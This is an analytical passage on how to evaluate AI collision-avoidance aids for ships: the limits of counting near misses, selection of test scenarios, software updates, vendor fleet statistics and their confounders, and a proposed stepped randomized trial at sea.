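Collisions are too rare for most trials. Rawson and Brito note that even the busy Dover Strait has only about 1.2 a year. Researchers therefore count near misses, such as passes closer than a set distance, and assume that

expected collisions = close encounters × probability that a close encounter becomes a collision

A fall in close encounters means proportionally fewer collisions only if the probability that an encounter ends in a collision stays the same, and an AI could change that probability. Suppose close encounters fall by 52% because the AI warns of ships early, but officers pay less attention to boats it cannot detect. If each remaining encounter becomes slightly more than twice as likely to end in a collision, the whole benefit disappears. *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that the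 Nautical Institute's research found that technology can shift risk instead of removing it.

Rawson and Brito tested the link between encounters and collisions by comparing a month of US ship-tracking data with past collisions in the same areas. The correlation was 0.61 for commercial ships but only 0.18 for fishing vessels, which often work close together on purpose. More than 10 nautical miles from the coast, it was close to zero. Gaps in tracking data and the small number of collisions offshore may partly explain this. For passenger and recreational vessels, hours of traffic predicted collisions better than the number of encounters did.

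The definition of an encounter also matters. Rawson and Brito describe two consultancies that assessed the same planned wind farm using different versions of the method. One predicted a 50% increase in collision risk, and the other 2.2%.

Road-safety researchers have tried to avoid assuming a fixed ratio of near misses to crashes. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes extreme value methods, which fit a curve to the closest passes and extend it to the point of contact. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews several recent uses of these methods. At sea, researchers could fit the curve to passing distances, but the method works only if collisions continue the same smooth pattern as near misses. That is doubtful if most near misses come from alert officers who pass too close to save time, while most collisions come from officers who never saw the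 other ship.

### From the simulator to the sea

Officers may benefit from an AI more or less than students or online volunteers do. Their experience raises the human-alone score, which leaves the AI less to add, but may also help them recognise bad advice. The simplest check is to give students and officers the same encounters in one experiment. If the team's lead over the human alone and over the AI alone is similar in both groups, the larger and cheaper student studies become more useful as evidence about officers.

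Short sessions may be too brief to show the loss of vigilance described earlier, but they can also understate an AI's benefit, because crews may need months to learn to use it well.

Tests also contain far more difficult encounters than an ordinary voyage. The eight Norwegian scenarios, for example, came from 1,010 recorded ferry crossings, and the researchers chose them because they were challenging. Suppose a team beats the AI by 10 points in difficult encounters but does half a point worse in routine ones, because officers sometimes override it needlessly. If 5% of encounters are difficult, the overall gain is

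0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.025 points

which is practically nothing. If only 1% are difficult, the team does about 0.4 points worse than the AI. A test therefore needs some routine encounters, and enough of them to detect small losses.

A medical study shows how to include many difficult cases without understating the AI's accuracy. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* used 250 scans, 130 of which the researchers expected to be hard for people to read. They chose the scans so that the AI's own accuracy stayed close to its accuracy on the full set of patients.

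A software update may change which encounters the AI gets wrong without changing how often it fails. If officers have learned to double-check the AI near small boats, and the new version instead misjudges ships that are overtaking, they may catch fewer of its errors.

The US Food and Drug Administration has proposed that makers of medical AI set out in advance which changes they may make and how they will control them. A shipping regulator could ask for something similar. After each update, the supplier would rerun the AI alone on a stored set of encounters and compare where and how often it fails with the results from before the update. New kinds of failure would require a new test with officers.

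### What the fleet figures show

The largest published figures from ships in service come from Orca AI, which sells the camera system described earlier. According to Marine Link's *Study From Orca AI, NorthStandard Highlights Role of AI on Navigational Safety* (2026), the company and the insurer NorthStandard analysed 139 ships over 10.8 million nautical miles. High-severity close encounters fell 52% between the first three months after installation and months 10 to 12.

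Earlier company figures are consistent with this. Cargo Insights reports that high-severity events fell from 3.3 to 1.4 per month on 107 container ships, and The Maritime Executive reports 27% fewer close encounters on 110 ships in 2022.

Falls this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The 107 ships would have had about 1,060 events in the first three months and 450 in the last three. But the studies of 139 and 107 ships both include only events after the system was installed, so they compare early use with later use and don't show how the ships performed without it. Several other changes could also have reduced close encounters.

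| Possible cause | How it could reduce close encounters | How a trial could deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Season or route | Ships meet less traffic or better weather in the later months | Compare them with ships without the system in the same months and waters |
| Coaching | Managers use the recorded data to correct captains | Coach all crews or none |
| Choice of ships | Owners start with ships that have had an unusually bad period, which would probably improve anyway | Choose the order of installation at random |
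| Counting | An update changes which encounters the system rates as severe | Keep one definition and count from independent tracking data |

The size of the fall seems to have varied by region. Marine Link reports falls of 36% in the North and Baltic Seas and 18% in the China Sea and Japan Sea. Both are smaller than the overall fall of 52%, so either other waters improved much more or the ships spent less time in busy waters.

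The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* reports that the shipowner Seaspan expanded its use of Orca AI from limited trials to 100 ships. Managers also used the system's data to give captains feedback on their manoeuvres and saw immediate improvements. This coaching may be a good reason to buy the system, but it is a different benefit from warning the officer on watch.

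A comparison group can change the estimate considerably. If close encounters fell by 52% on ships with the system and by 40% on similar ships without it over the same months, the system would account for only a 20% reduction (0.48/0.60 = 0.80).

### What a controlled trial at sea would need

None of these fleet figures comes from a controlled comparison. One way to make such a comparison is to hide the AI's output from the crew at first. This measures how the crew performs without the AI, while the equipment records which ships the AI detects and what it would advise, including what to do first.

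The company can then switch on the display in stages, in random order. With 60 ships, the schedule might look like this:

| Ships | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Months 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | Silent | On | On | On | On |
| 16–30 | Silent | Silent | On | On | On |
| 31–45 | Silent | Silent | Silent | On | On |
| 46–60 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | On |

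From month 4 to month 12, the researchers can compare ships with and without the display in the same season. Every ship also has at least three months of silent running as its own baseline. The analysis should include all watches after the display goes on, even those in which officers ignored it. Officers shouldn't move from a ship with the display to one without it during the trial, because they could take new habits with them. The software should stay the same for the 15 months, except for urgent safety fixes.

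Someone other than the supplier should count the close encounters. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *New SafeMTS Study Highlights AI Innovations to Boost Maritime Safety* describes a United States programme, SafeMTS, that gathers near-miss data from the commercial maritime industry and has a government agency look after it. Crew reports alone wouldn't be enough, since officers can't report a near miss they didn't notice. Tracks from coastal radar and AIS would catch more near misses.

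This trial could show augmentation but not complementarity, because the AI never steers. Researchers could have the AI handle the recorded encounters in a simulator, but they would have to model how the other ships would have responded. Where the rules permit supervised autonomy, they could also let the AI steer in randomly chosen stretches of open water, but an officer would have to be ready to intervene, so the AI would not be working entirely alone.
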